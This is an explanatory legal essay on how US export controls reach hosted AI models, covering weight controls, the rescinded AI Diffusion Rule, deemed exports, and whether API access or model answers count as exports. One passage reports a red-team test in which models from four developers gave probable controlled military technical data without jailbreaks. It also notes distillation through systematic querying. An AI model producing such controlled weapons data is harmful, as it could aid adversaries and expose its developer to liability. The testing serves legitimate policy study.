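# Export controls on hosted AI models: vetted access, general availability and leaks from trusted partners

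## What hosted models are and how export control works

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or sharing them with foreigners in its own country. Governments wrote these laws with weapons, machines and computer chips in mind. They fit hosted AI models awkwardly, because people use a hosted model over the internet while the model itself stays on computers run by its developer or a cloud company. Some developers offer their most capable models to a small approved group first and to everyone later. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two such models. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, counts this as the first use of export controls against access to an AI model.

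### How a model reaches its users

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model, so ways of distributing a model differ mainly in who holds the weights.

In the most closed arrangement, only the company's own staff use the model. They test it, write code with it or use it to build the next model, and the company can switch it off at any time. Export law can still matter, because an AI company's staff usually include foreign nationals, some of whom work directly with the weights.

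Hosted access means using a model through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets a customer's software send requests to the provider's). The model's weights stay on the provider's servers, which run the model on the user's prompt and send back a reply, usually text or computer code. A provider may limit access to vetted partners, which are organisations that it or a government has approved to use a model that is closed to the public. Each partner uses the model through an account or a secret key. The provider can cancel one partner's key, allow that partner fewer requests, tighten its filters or replace the model it uses, without changing other partners' access.

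General availability begins when any ordinary customer can use the hosted model. The weights may be as secret as before, and customers still receive only the model's replies, but the provider knows less about who its users are. It can still close any or all accounts, but it may be unable to identify a particular class of user. Rozenshtein explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it complied with the June order by withdrawing both models from everyone within hours.

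After a provider cancels their access, users still have the answers they saved. Someone with a large collection of these answers can train another model on them so that it acquires some of the original's abilities, which is called distillation. The two main ways for providers to recognise the result are watermarks and fingerprints. A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider places in a model's output so that someone can later test where a text came from. A fingerprint is a natural or planted trait of the model itself that identifies copies or derivatives.

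A developer may also place the weights with a cloud company, which then serves the model to its own customers from its own data centres. Those customers get the same access as any other hosted user. But the weights are now on the cloud company's machines, and the developer's ability to take them back depends on a contract, encryption, and the company's honesty and competence. The location of the data centre also matters, because copying the weights to a server in another country sends the weights themselves out of the country, which an API reply does not.

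The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Users can run the model offline, retrain it and strip out its safeguards. The developer can attach terms of use and stop issuing new versions, but it has no practical way to recall copies already downloaded.

### Rules, statute and common lists

Most of the export law that bears on AI concerns dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. The governing statute in the United States is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, or ECRA. Its definition of "dual-use", in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2020), covers applications in terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and law enforcement as well as military ones. An "item" can be a commodity, software or technology, including knowledge. The Act says the government is to consider the effect on the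 American economy before it imposes a control. Its policy section also says that controls by one country alone are generally less effective when buyers can find the same thing elsewhere.

The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The EAR are older than the 2018 Export Control Reform Act and for years rested on emergency powers. One motive for the Act was to give them a permanent legal basis, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021), an overview for Congress, describes balancing national security against exporters' competitiveness as a decades-old difficulty. The State Department controls munitions and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission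 controls nuclear reactors, each under separate rules.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the EAR cover every item in the United States, every US-origin item anywhere, and some foreign products that contain US components or derive from US technology. Being covered does not by itself mean that an item needs a licence. Covered items that are not on the control list are called EAR99, and exporters can send them to most places without a licence. The EAR do not cover some information, including the results of fundamental research and the contents of patents. Section 734.7 also excludes "published" technology and software, meaning technology and software that someone has made available to the public without restriction. A generally available hosted model fits this exclusion awkwardly, because anyone may use the model but users cannot inspect it.

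The rules apply when a company performs one of several regulated acts. An export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner. A reexport takes the item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes who uses the item, or for what, within a single foreign country. A deemed export happens when someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person, and the law treats it as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. In the rules, "release" means only revealing technology or source code to a foreign person, either by letting the person inspect something that discloses it or by passing it on in speech or writing. US citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected persons such as refugees are not foreign persons, so an immigrant with a green card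 can read material that a colleague on a work visa may not be allowed to read.

National lists achieve little if a neighbouring country sells the same machine freely, so 42 states agree common lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members include Russia but not China. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*, it replaced COCOM, a Cold War committee whose East-West focus had become outdated, in 1996. It has one list for munitions and one for dual-use goods and technologies. Every decision needs consensus, so any member can veto an addition. The World Trade Organization describes the commitments as politically binding. Each state writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. The members last agreed changes in December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*, and those changes take effect on different dates in different states.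 A government can also control items that the other members have not agreed to control, and the American list has many such entries.

### A drawing sent to a foreign engineer

Suppose a manufacturer in Ohio builds a precision milling machine, and an employee emails a production drawing to an engineer at a customer's factory abroad.

The first step is to classify the drawing. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, and names drawings and blueprints among the forms it can take. Whether the EAR list this particular drawing depends on the machine. In the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the entry for machine tools, 2B001, includes milling machines with five or more axes that can move in coordination, if they return to the same position to within 0.9 micrometres along a linear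 axis less than a metre long. Technology for producing such a machine has a separate entry, 2E002.

These codes are Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs), and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 738* explains how to read them. The 2 stands for materials processing and the E for technology (a D would mean software). Final digits between 000 and 099 mean that national security is a reason for the control. This drawing is also controlled for nuclear nonproliferation and anti-terrorism reasons.

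The next step is to classify the act. E-mailing the drawing to a factory abroad is an export because it sends the drawing out of the country. If the engineer instead studied it on a colleague's screen while visiting Ohio on a business visa, the company would have made a deemed export. If the engineer later forwards the file to a plant in a third country, that is a reexport, and giving it to a different firm in the same country is an in-country transfer. Export lawyers use the term diversion when a controlled item passes to a user, a use or a place that nobody authorised, and much of the licensing paperwork exists to prevent it.

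An unclassified file encrypted end to end to the government's standards can cross the border without counting as an export, as long as nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. This exemption covers only the file's transfer, so a company that needs a licence to share a drawing with a foreign engineer also needs one to knowingly give that engineer the key.

The company then checks the destination. Each reason for control corresponds to a column in the Commerce Country Chart, and an X where that column meets the engineer's country means that the company needs a licence. Some of the columns differ between the drawing and the machine. For national security, the machine falls under column 2 and the production technology under column 1. The company may therefore need a licence to send a customer the drawings but not the machine.

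An X on the chart does not always mean that the company must apply for a licence, because the EAR contain licence exceptions, which are standing permissions with conditions. The entry for the drawing lists an exception for technology and software, known as TSR, and the company would have to check whether the engineer's country and the transaction qualify. Exceptions must overcome every licence requirement shown on the chart. In a sample analysis from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an exporter cannot use one exception for a $10,000 shipment to Chad because that exception has a $5,000 limit, so the exporter checks the conditions of another. If no exception fits, the exporter applies to BIS for a licence and waits for a decision.

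All of this assumes that the item is on the list. Catch-all rules, most of them in part 744 of the EAR, depend on the user or the use instead, and can require a licence even for an EAR99 drawing of a garden tool. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one of them, section 744.22, covers military-intelligence uses and users from countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. BIS can also send an is-informed letter to tell one company that it now needs a licence for the exports named in the letter, without a public rule or comment period. BIS has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, and one sent to the firm in Ohio could require a licence for a drawing that the firm sent freely the day before.

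### What a prompt and its reply engage

Suppose that instead of writing to Ohio, the engineer opens an account with an American provider of a hosted model. She describes the machine she wants to build and asks how to hold the tolerance on its main spindle. The model replies with two pages of instructions.

The two pages have left the United States. If they contain information necessary for producing a controlled machine, they are much like the drawing, though the model may have assembled them from published textbooks or got them wrong. The provider cannot classify a reply before it exists, and it sends far too many replies for an export lawyer to read each one. The model's weights have not left the country. According to the Harvard Law Review, a hosted user does not see the weights, architecture or source code. Whether using a model can amount to a release of the model is disputed. The destination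 is also uncertain, because the provider may know where a payment card was issued but not its owner's citizenship.

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that a control on a hosted model could therefore restrict: the weights, the dangerous content that the model can produce, or any access to the running model. The machine-tool rules already cover weights, since a file of weights can be sent abroad much as a drawing can. They can perhaps be stretched to cover dangerous content, one reply at a time. Access to the running model has no close parallel with sending a drawing, because the user gets the use of something that never leaves its owner's possession.

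## When model weights need an export licence

Model weights fit export law better than hosted access does, because BIS already had a settled approach to files that cross the border. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the agency has long treated sending code out of the United States, or offering software for download abroad, as an export. In several advisory opinions, it found no export where a company let foreigners use software on an American server, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Copying weights abroad matches what BIS treats as an export, while ordinary use of a hosted model looks more like the server use in those opinions.

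The weights are also the hardest part of a model to replace. Its architecture, the arrangement of its calculations, is often public. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argues that a competitor may find it much easier to reverse-engineer the architecture and supporting code than to train new weights. BIS also considered weights riskier than chips, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. BIS controlled where the weights were, so it could leave ordinary customers alone, and it placed no new restrictions on apps or APIs.

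### The AI Diffusion Rule

That document, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It is the only American rule to have put the weights of general-purpose models on the control list. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also created a new classification number for weights, ECCN 4E091. The entry covered closed-weight models, whose developers do not release the weights publicly. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gives the starting threshold as 10²⁶ computational operations in training, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication.

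Exporters needed a licence to send such weights to any country, including allies. BIS saw some risk of theft or diversion even when an approved company held the weights in a friendly country with good export controls. AGORA's archived copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), lists 18 favoured destinations besides the United States. They include Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and much of western Europe, but not Switzerland, Poland, Israel or India. For recipients with headquarters anywhere else, BIS would start from a presumption of denial, so applicants had to expect a refusal.

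A licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization let companies from the favoured destinations receive the weights without applying for a licence, provided they stored them securely and outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Eligibility depended on where the company or its parent had its headquarters. A French company could therefore have kept the weights in a secure data centre in Brazil, while a Brazilian company would have needed a licence even to keep them in France.

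The rule covered some weights that had never been in the United States. American export law already applied to certain foreign goods made with American technology, under foreign direct product rules, and BIS wrote a new one for weights. 4E091 weights produced in a data centre outside the United States were subject to the EAR if the data centre, or a major component of it, was an advanced chip or computer subject to the EAR. The law firm King & Spalding describes this as a control on weights that foreign developers produce with advanced chips made using US technology or equipment. A laboratory in Seoul that trained a large enough model on such chips would have had to meet the conditions of an exception before copying its own model to a server in Tokyo. A note extended the control to foreign-made weights that someone had fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose) or quantised (rounded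 to make the file smaller).

Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), another law firm's account, lists the new controls on weights among the changes that AI and computing companies needed to study. BIS added a "red flag", its term for a warning sign that an exporter must look into, for any cloud provider helping to train a 4E091 model for a customer from outside the favoured destinations. The provider had to ask whether the customer meant to export the finished model. If so, the provider had to apply for any necessary licence or tell the customer to do so. A provider that did neither risked aiding and abetting a violation.

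### Counting to 10²⁶

Developers usually estimate the computing that goes into training with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters here are the individual weights, and tokens are the word fragments a model takes in. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to process the text and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, so the estimate counts only these "active" parameters.

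Take a closed model with 5 × 10¹¹ active parameters and a training run of 4 × 10¹³ tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶

This model exceeds the threshold, and its developer could have known this before training began. Training on a fifth fewer tokens would have brought the total to 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations and kept the weights outside 4E091.

Open-weight models were exempt whatever their size. Published technology is outside the EAR anyway, and BIS added that its data-centre conditions should not prevent a developer from deliberately publishing its weights. Some closed models were also exempt. BIS would identify the most advanced published model, as measured by a range of widely used benchmarks, and work out how many operations a developer needed to train a model that capable. Closed models trained with fewer operations were not controlled.

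Suppose the developer in the example does nothing, and a year later a rival publishes an open model that outperforms every earlier open one. If training a model that good takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the closed model, trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶, is no longer controlled under 4E091. Its developer could then decide for itself that the weights were uncontrolled, or ask BIS to confirm it. The exemption applied whichever country the open model came from, so a Chinese company could have removed the controls on American weights by publishing its own.

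The exemption made sense because there is little point in guarding a model when foreigners can download an equally good one. But the test compared amounts of computing, and capability mattered only for the open model. A closed model that was better than any open one would still be exempt if its developer had used little enough computing to train it. Conversely, if the open model's developer had found a more efficient method and needed only 8 × 10²⁵ operations, the closed model at 1.2 × 10²⁶ would stay under control, even though anyone could download its equal. The exemption therefore worked best when open developers used about as much computing as closed ones to reach the same capability.

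### Conditions for storage abroad

The exception for favoured companies set detailed rules for the building, the computers and the staff. The data centre had to meet standards in line with FedRAMP High, the US government's security level for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. An outside assessor had to attest to this every year. BIS banned windows in the server core areas and required either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response.

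The weights had to sit on devices that held no other organisation's data. The operator had to determine the data rate each connection to the weights needed for its proper purpose, and cap it at that rate. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less at the permitted rate, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API. Extracting a one-terabyte file in six months takes about 63 kilobytes a second, and a busy service's normal replies would exceed that, so the API condition would have applied to almost any commercial service. It is an early legal version of the weight security that some developers now practise for their own reasons.

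Operators could not give unescorted access to the data centre to staff who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another arms-embargoed country. Staff who had worked for private companies from those countries needed extra vetting. Operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet all these conditions, but BIS gave up enforcing the rule eight months earlier.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

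The rest of the rule was to bind exporters from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler had instructed BIS officials not to enforce it. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, quotes BIS as calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". BIS promised a much simpler one.

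The press release did not repeal the Diffusion Rule, and the formal repeal was slow to come. In February 2026 BIS sent the White House budget office a final rule to carry out the administration's AI Action Plan. According to the official agenda entry, BIS intended to rescind portions of the Diffusion Rule. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, reports that BIS withdrew the final rule in March.

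Meanwhile Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, whether the press release was a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The office answered yes on 12 May 2026, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). More importantly for exporters, it also found that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect until the department finished repealing it. The department acknowledged that the text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. In its mid-year review, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found the position unchanged.

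When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, a control on model weights was still in the regulations, but nobody was enforcing it. Even if enforced, it would have been little use against a hosted model, because BIS had written it to exclude API access.

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the regulations that had carried out the Diffusion Rule, noting that it had never enforced them. It did so in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule mainly about renting out computing power from foreign data centres. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) lists ECCN 4E091 among the provisions removed. BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule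 for advanced chips. The equivalent rule for foreign-made weights had applied only to items in 4E091, so it no longer covers anything.

### What can still reach weights

Unpublished American model weights are still subject to the EAR, although the entry for them was removed from the control list. Unless another entry describes them, they are now EAR99 items, which seldom need a licence.

The main exceptions come from the catch-all rules in part 744. A developer needs a licence to send even EAR99 weights abroad if it knows that the recipient will use them for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for certain missiles. Knowledge includes awareness that such use is highly probable. The rule on military-intelligence users works similarly, and the Entity List names organisations that cannot receive specified items, often everything subject to the EAR, without a licence. These rules suit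 sales to known customers but are weaker when the weights are copied onward, because the developer may know nothing about later recipients.

BIS could also list weights again through a process that Congress created in the Export Control Reform Act for "emerging and foundational technologies". After a public comment period, several departments together identify technologies essential to national security, which the Commerce Department must then control. At a minimum, it must require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. The Act's example of an interim control is telling a person that an export needs a licence, which is how an is-informed letter works. In 2018 BIS asked for public comment on a list of candidate technologies that included AI and machine learning, but it has not used the process to list the weights of general-purpose models.

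A faster route is the temporary category 0Y521, which BIS created in 2012 for items it wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. The Y stands for whichever letter fits the item, so software becomes 0D521 and technology 0E521. BIS can use the category when an item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or when foreign policy reasons justify control. Exporters then need a licence for every country except Canada, and almost no exemptions apply. The classification lasts a year. BIS can extend it for two more years if the US government has proposed a matching control to the relevant international group, and for longer only if the Under Secretary finds that national security or foreign policy calls for it.

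BIS has used this category for AI once, in January 2020, for software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images. To be covered, the software had to have a graphical interface in which a user marks examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house. It also had to adjust those examples for scale, colour and rotation, train a network on them, and use the network to find the same object in other images. The control took effect the day BIS published it. BIS took public comments afterwards and renewed the control a year later.

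The precedent shows that BIS can add AI software to the list quickly, but it is a less helpful guide to controlling weights. The 2020 entry described a narrow tool by what it did, whereas a general-purpose model does thousands of things, most of them harmless. To control weights, BIS would have to name a particular model, use a threshold like the one in 4E091, or define a dangerous ability and a way to test for it. None of these options would cover weights that a developer had already published.

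### Employees who handle the weights

Under the deemed export rules, a worldwide licence requirement could have forced AI laboratories to seek permission for much of their research staff. BIS avoided this in the Diffusion Rule by exempting deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or another favoured destination. A Chinese engineer with a regular job at an American laboratory could therefore have worked on the weights without a licence. The exemption did not cover sending the weights to that engineer during a visit home, which would have been an ordinary export. It also did not cover an outside researcher on a short visit or the US-based staff of an Indian company.

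The repeal removed the exemption along with the requirement. This makes little difference now, because EAR99 technology seldom needs a licence for a deemed export. It would matter if BIS hurriedly reimposed controls on weights. A 0E521 entry without a similar exemption, or a broadly worded letter to a single company, could require a licence to share weights with a British engineer as well as a Chinese one.

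The repeal also reopened the question of whether weights are legally software or technology. Deemed export rules do not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS described AI models as software programs but classified their weights under group E, for technology. Without that entry, a developer could argue that weights are closer to object code. If so, a foreign employee could handle them in the United States without a deemed export.

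Even if weights count as technology, a release has to reveal something to the foreign person. An engineer who copies the weights file to her own machine has all of it, although she could learn almost nothing by reading the numbers. A colleague who only submits jobs to a cluster that runs the model may never see the weights, much like an outside customer using the API.

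## Whether access through an API is an export

The EAR contain no rule written for hosted models, so lawyers argue from the general definitions of export and release and from BIS's guidance to cloud companies since 2009. Most of that material suggests that access alone is not an export. The model's outputs are harder to classify, because they can contain information that would need a licence if an engineer sent it by email.

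### Two engineers, one question

Suppose an Indian citizen working in Ohio on a temporary visa asks the same model the same question that the engineer abroad asked about her milling machine's spindle. The provider runs the model on servers in Virginia.

The first engineer sends a question into the United States, so the provider exports nothing by receiving it. The weights stay in Virginia, and the provider sends only the answer abroad.

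Whether the EAR apply to the answer depends on its contents. Two pages of advice about spindles can count only as technology. If she had asked for a program to control the spindle, the reply would also have contained source code, but the model would have written that code for her, and it would not reveal any of the model's own source code.

Most replies raise no licensing problem, because they repeat published text or are EAR99. The two pages do raise one if they amount to production technology under 2E002, the entry that covers machine tools like this one.

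The second engineer gets the same answer in Ohio, so nothing leaves the country. Section 734.13(b) of the EAR could still make the answer a deemed export to India, but only if the provider has released technology or source code to him. Section 734.15 defines release to include written exchanges as well as inspection, so the provider has released any technology the answer contains. The engineer has not inspected the weights or anything else inside the model. Even giving him a copy of the model's software in object code would not have been a deemed export.

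So for API access to count as an export, the provider must have sent something to the engineer abroad or revealed something to the engineer in Ohio. It sent or revealed the model's answer, but not the model itself.

### What BIS told cloud companies

BIS answers companies' questions in advisory opinions, three of which (from 2009, 2011 and 2014) deal with cloud services. In January 2009 it concluded that the EAR do not cover the service of providing computing capacity through a cloud or a grid (many linked computers that share a job). It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), reads all three opinions as consistently holding that remote use of cloud software is neither an export nor a deemed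 export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies across the industry have relied on the opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

A hosted model easily meets most of BIS's conditions for software on an American server (no download, code, licence key or controlled technology). Customers cannot download the model, and any program they install to send requests contains no part of it. Each customer's API key identifies an account on the provider's server, whereas a licence key unlocks a copy of software. The condition about controlled technology is harder to meet, because a provider cannot guarantee that every answer will be free of it. The opinions therefore protect access to the model more securely than they protect its answers.

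According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in a 2016 final rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. If a foreign technician has a password for a server full of controlled drawings but never opens them, she has had potential access, but the company has released nothing to her. A customer of a hosted model has even less access than the technician, because the customer's API key does not open the weights file.

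BIS could change its position. An advisory opinion does not have the force of regulation, and these three are older than today's AI models. A customer who rented computing capacity in 2009 brought her own programs and data, whereas the provider of a model supplies most of the knowledge in each answer. That is a good reason to look more closely at what the answers contain, but it does not mean the customer sees any more of the provider's own technology.

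### Access as a release

In its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department treated access through an API as a release. The law firm Mayer Brown calls this novel and says the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. To count as technology, a model would have to be information for developing, producing or using some other item, and the letter did not name one. The definition of technology in the Export Administration Regulations does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, long before anyone sold access to a language model.

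The best argument for this theory starts from the purpose of export controls. A foreign intelligence service that wants help finding software flaws may not care who holds the weights, as long as it can keep querying the model. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control already restricts some services for similar reasons, including certain "cloud-based services" under its sanctions on Russia. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the Commerce Department may argue by analogy with these sanctions.

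The analogy is weak because the sanctions rest on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict foreign exchange transactions and dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest. The Export Control Reform Act gives the Commerce Department power over exports of items, and a power to restrict services under the sanctions statute does not change the meaning of "release" in the export rules.

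The government would also have trouble using the sanctions statute against a hosted model. The statute's Berman Amendment bars controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign threats to American communications technology, is another possible basis, but it covers imports and requires agencies to determine which countries or persons are foreign adversaries. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. The essay concludes that no single set of rules clearly supports a ban on foreign access.

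Treating access as a release would also affect far more than AI. If using hosted software releases it, a foreigner who opens an online spreadsheet has received an export. Few such exports would need a licence, but companies that host listed software would need permission to keep serving customers they had served for years in reliance on the advisory opinions. Mayer Brown warns that the letter's reasoning could extend to any company that sells AI-driven cloud products, particularly security tools that find vulnerabilities. These effects don't make the theory wrong. The text of the rules provides a stronger objection, because a release has to reveal technology or source code, and someone who uses a running model learns almost nothing about how it works.

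### Distillation and object code

The government could accept that a single exchange reveals nothing about the model but argue that many exchanges together reveal enough to make distillation possible. Anthropic has itself warned that foreign laboratories such as China's DeepSeek have extracted capabilities from its models by querying them systematically. On this argument, a provider that lets foreigners query a model is in effect exporting it piece by piece.

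The Harvard Law Review essay compares access to a model with handing over object code. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from it to the source code, with difficulty and inefficiently. If that possibility does not make handing over object code a release, the essay argues, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one. BIS's 2016 statements about potential access support the same conclusion.

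The comparison helps the engineer in Ohio more than the engineer abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export. For a customer abroad, the provider has a stronger argument that it has not sent her the model in any form. BIS also chose to write the exclusion into its rules, and it could choose differently for AI models. The exclusion shows that the present rules allow some risk of reverse engineering, but it does not show that they must allow every such risk.

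The provider's case is stronger in one respect than the comparison with reverse engineering suggests. Reverse engineering a program recovers something close to its source code. A rival who distills a model gets a new set of weights that gives similar answers, but doesn't learn the original weights, which the provider keeps secret.

The government's best reply is that distillation actually happens. A laboratory that has sent an enormous number of prompts and trained a competing model on the answers had more than "potential access". But this is a reason to act against that laboratory and its accounts. It doesn't explain why the engineer who asked one question about a spindle should need a licence, since nobody can distil a model from a single answer.

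### Answers as controlled technology

A control on a model's answers avoids the dispute about release, because the provider plainly reveals each answer to the user. According to Rozenshtein, the EAR's definition of technology arguably covers some of a model's output. His example is an answer that helps an adversary carry out a cyberattack, since the EAR cover some equipment and software for such attacks. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS may have had something similar in mind in June, and wanted to address the offensive material that two particular models could produce, but not to claim authority over AI models in general.

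Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the fullest case for this theory. It argues that the definition depends on what the information is, regardless of who or what produced it. A schematic for a missile guidance system is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. The State Department's rules for military items, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), define "technical data" in a similar way.

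The Law Reform Institute tested whether models can produce such data. It asked publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of military equipment on the State Department's munitions list. An expert who had analysed for the department whether items fell under its rules helped assess the answers. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers asked plainly, without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

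The institute presented this as a proof of concept. Nobody built the items to check the instructions, and the testers did not measure how often models give such answers. They also kept the categories secret to avoid helping people evade the rules. The test concerned military items, so it provides only indirect evidence about the dual-use technology that BIS controls. Still, the institute got these results without special effort, and a determined user would probably get more.

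If a model's answer is an export, the exporter under the EAR is the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of items out of the country. Just Security concludes that for a closed model this is the company that developed it and gave the user access. The foreign user is the recipient, and the company decides whom to admit and which safeguards to install. Civil liability for export violations is strict, meaning the government does not have to show intent. A company could therefore be liable even if a user tricked its model into giving the answer.

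Two parts of the EAR narrow the theory. The EAR exclude published information, and much of what models write repeats it, although Just Security argues that a model can also combine scattered facts into something nobody has published. As Mayer Brown notes, the EAR also use the word "required", which they define as the part of the technology peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. An unpublished procedure for making a five-axis machine repeat its position to within 0.9 micrometres might meet this test, but general advice about bearings and cooling would not, because it applies to thousands of ordinary machines.

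The Harvard Law Review essay also objects that when the government restricts a whole model because of what it might write, the answers do not exist yet, so access to them is again only potential. This is a good argument against requiring a licence before anyone can use the model, but it does not help a provider whose model has already sent controlled instructions abroad.

Compliance would be very difficult. An expert may need hours to decide whether a piece of technical information is controlled, and must also know who will receive it and where. In Just Security's examples, a company might need no licence to send information to a Canadian in Canada, but sharing the same information with a South African in the United States could be a deemed export. Sending it to a Russian in Russia might be illegal. A model answers within seconds, and users can lie about their nationality and location. Developers'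 filters for dangerous requests do not reliably recognise legal categories that depend on the technical details, the recipient and what others have already published.

A developer could instead block every subject that the EAR and ITAR touch. These subjects include much of aerospace and advanced manufacturing, so the model would lose a large part of its legitimate uses, while Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot would face no comparable restrictions. BIS can relax controls on items available from foreign sources, but it decides item by item. Just Security recommends that the agencies concentrate on the most sensitive subjects and accept that no filter will catch everything.

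The same theory applies to a developer's own staff. An early internal model may lack the safeguards of the public version, and a foreign employee who obtains controlled information from it may have received a deemed export. Universities and defence companies already manage this risk with technology control plans, which combine staff screening, training, physical and digital security and regular audits. An AI laboratory could adopt the same measures and log its employees' exchanges with internal models.

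This theory has the firmest basis of the three in the text of the EAR, but it justifies the narrowest control. It would support filters, logs and penalties for particular answers, but it does not by itself make every foreign user's access an export. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on all foreign access would need a preventive justification, namely that the provider's safeguards are not good enough to stop the dangerous answers.

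### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority over remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which, according to Mayer Brown, would amend the Export Control Reform Act to authorise BIS to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The bill was still pending on 30 June 2026.

Such a power would suit hosted models much better than the definition of release does, because it could apply to a foreign customer who uses a model's weights over a network but never sees them. But the bill would only authorise BIS to act, so the agency would still have to decide which items and users to cover. If the power covered only items on the control list, rather than everything subject to the EAR, BIS would have to put weights back on the list before it could control remote use of them.

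Rozenshtein takes the bill as evidence of a gap in current law. He writes that the House thought the bill necessary because export controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use American software as a service. Mayer Brown draws the same conclusion and says the June letter seems to assume a power that the bill would create.

The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about existing law, and courts are wary of interpreting a statute by what one chamber of a later Congress did. The bill is more persuasive alongside the advisory opinions, because together they suggest that BIS and the House understood the existing law the same way.

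### Renting chips and buying answers

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used its existing powers to restrict one kind of remote access. Its interim final rule, which also repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November, added section 744.24 to the EAR. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the controls on advanced chips. ("Super intelligence" is the term an executive order substituted for "artificial intelligence".)

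The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attached the new requirement to the chips rather than declaring remote access to be an export. A company now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre that provides "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The rule therefore covers access by the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, because it does not see the same security threat in them.

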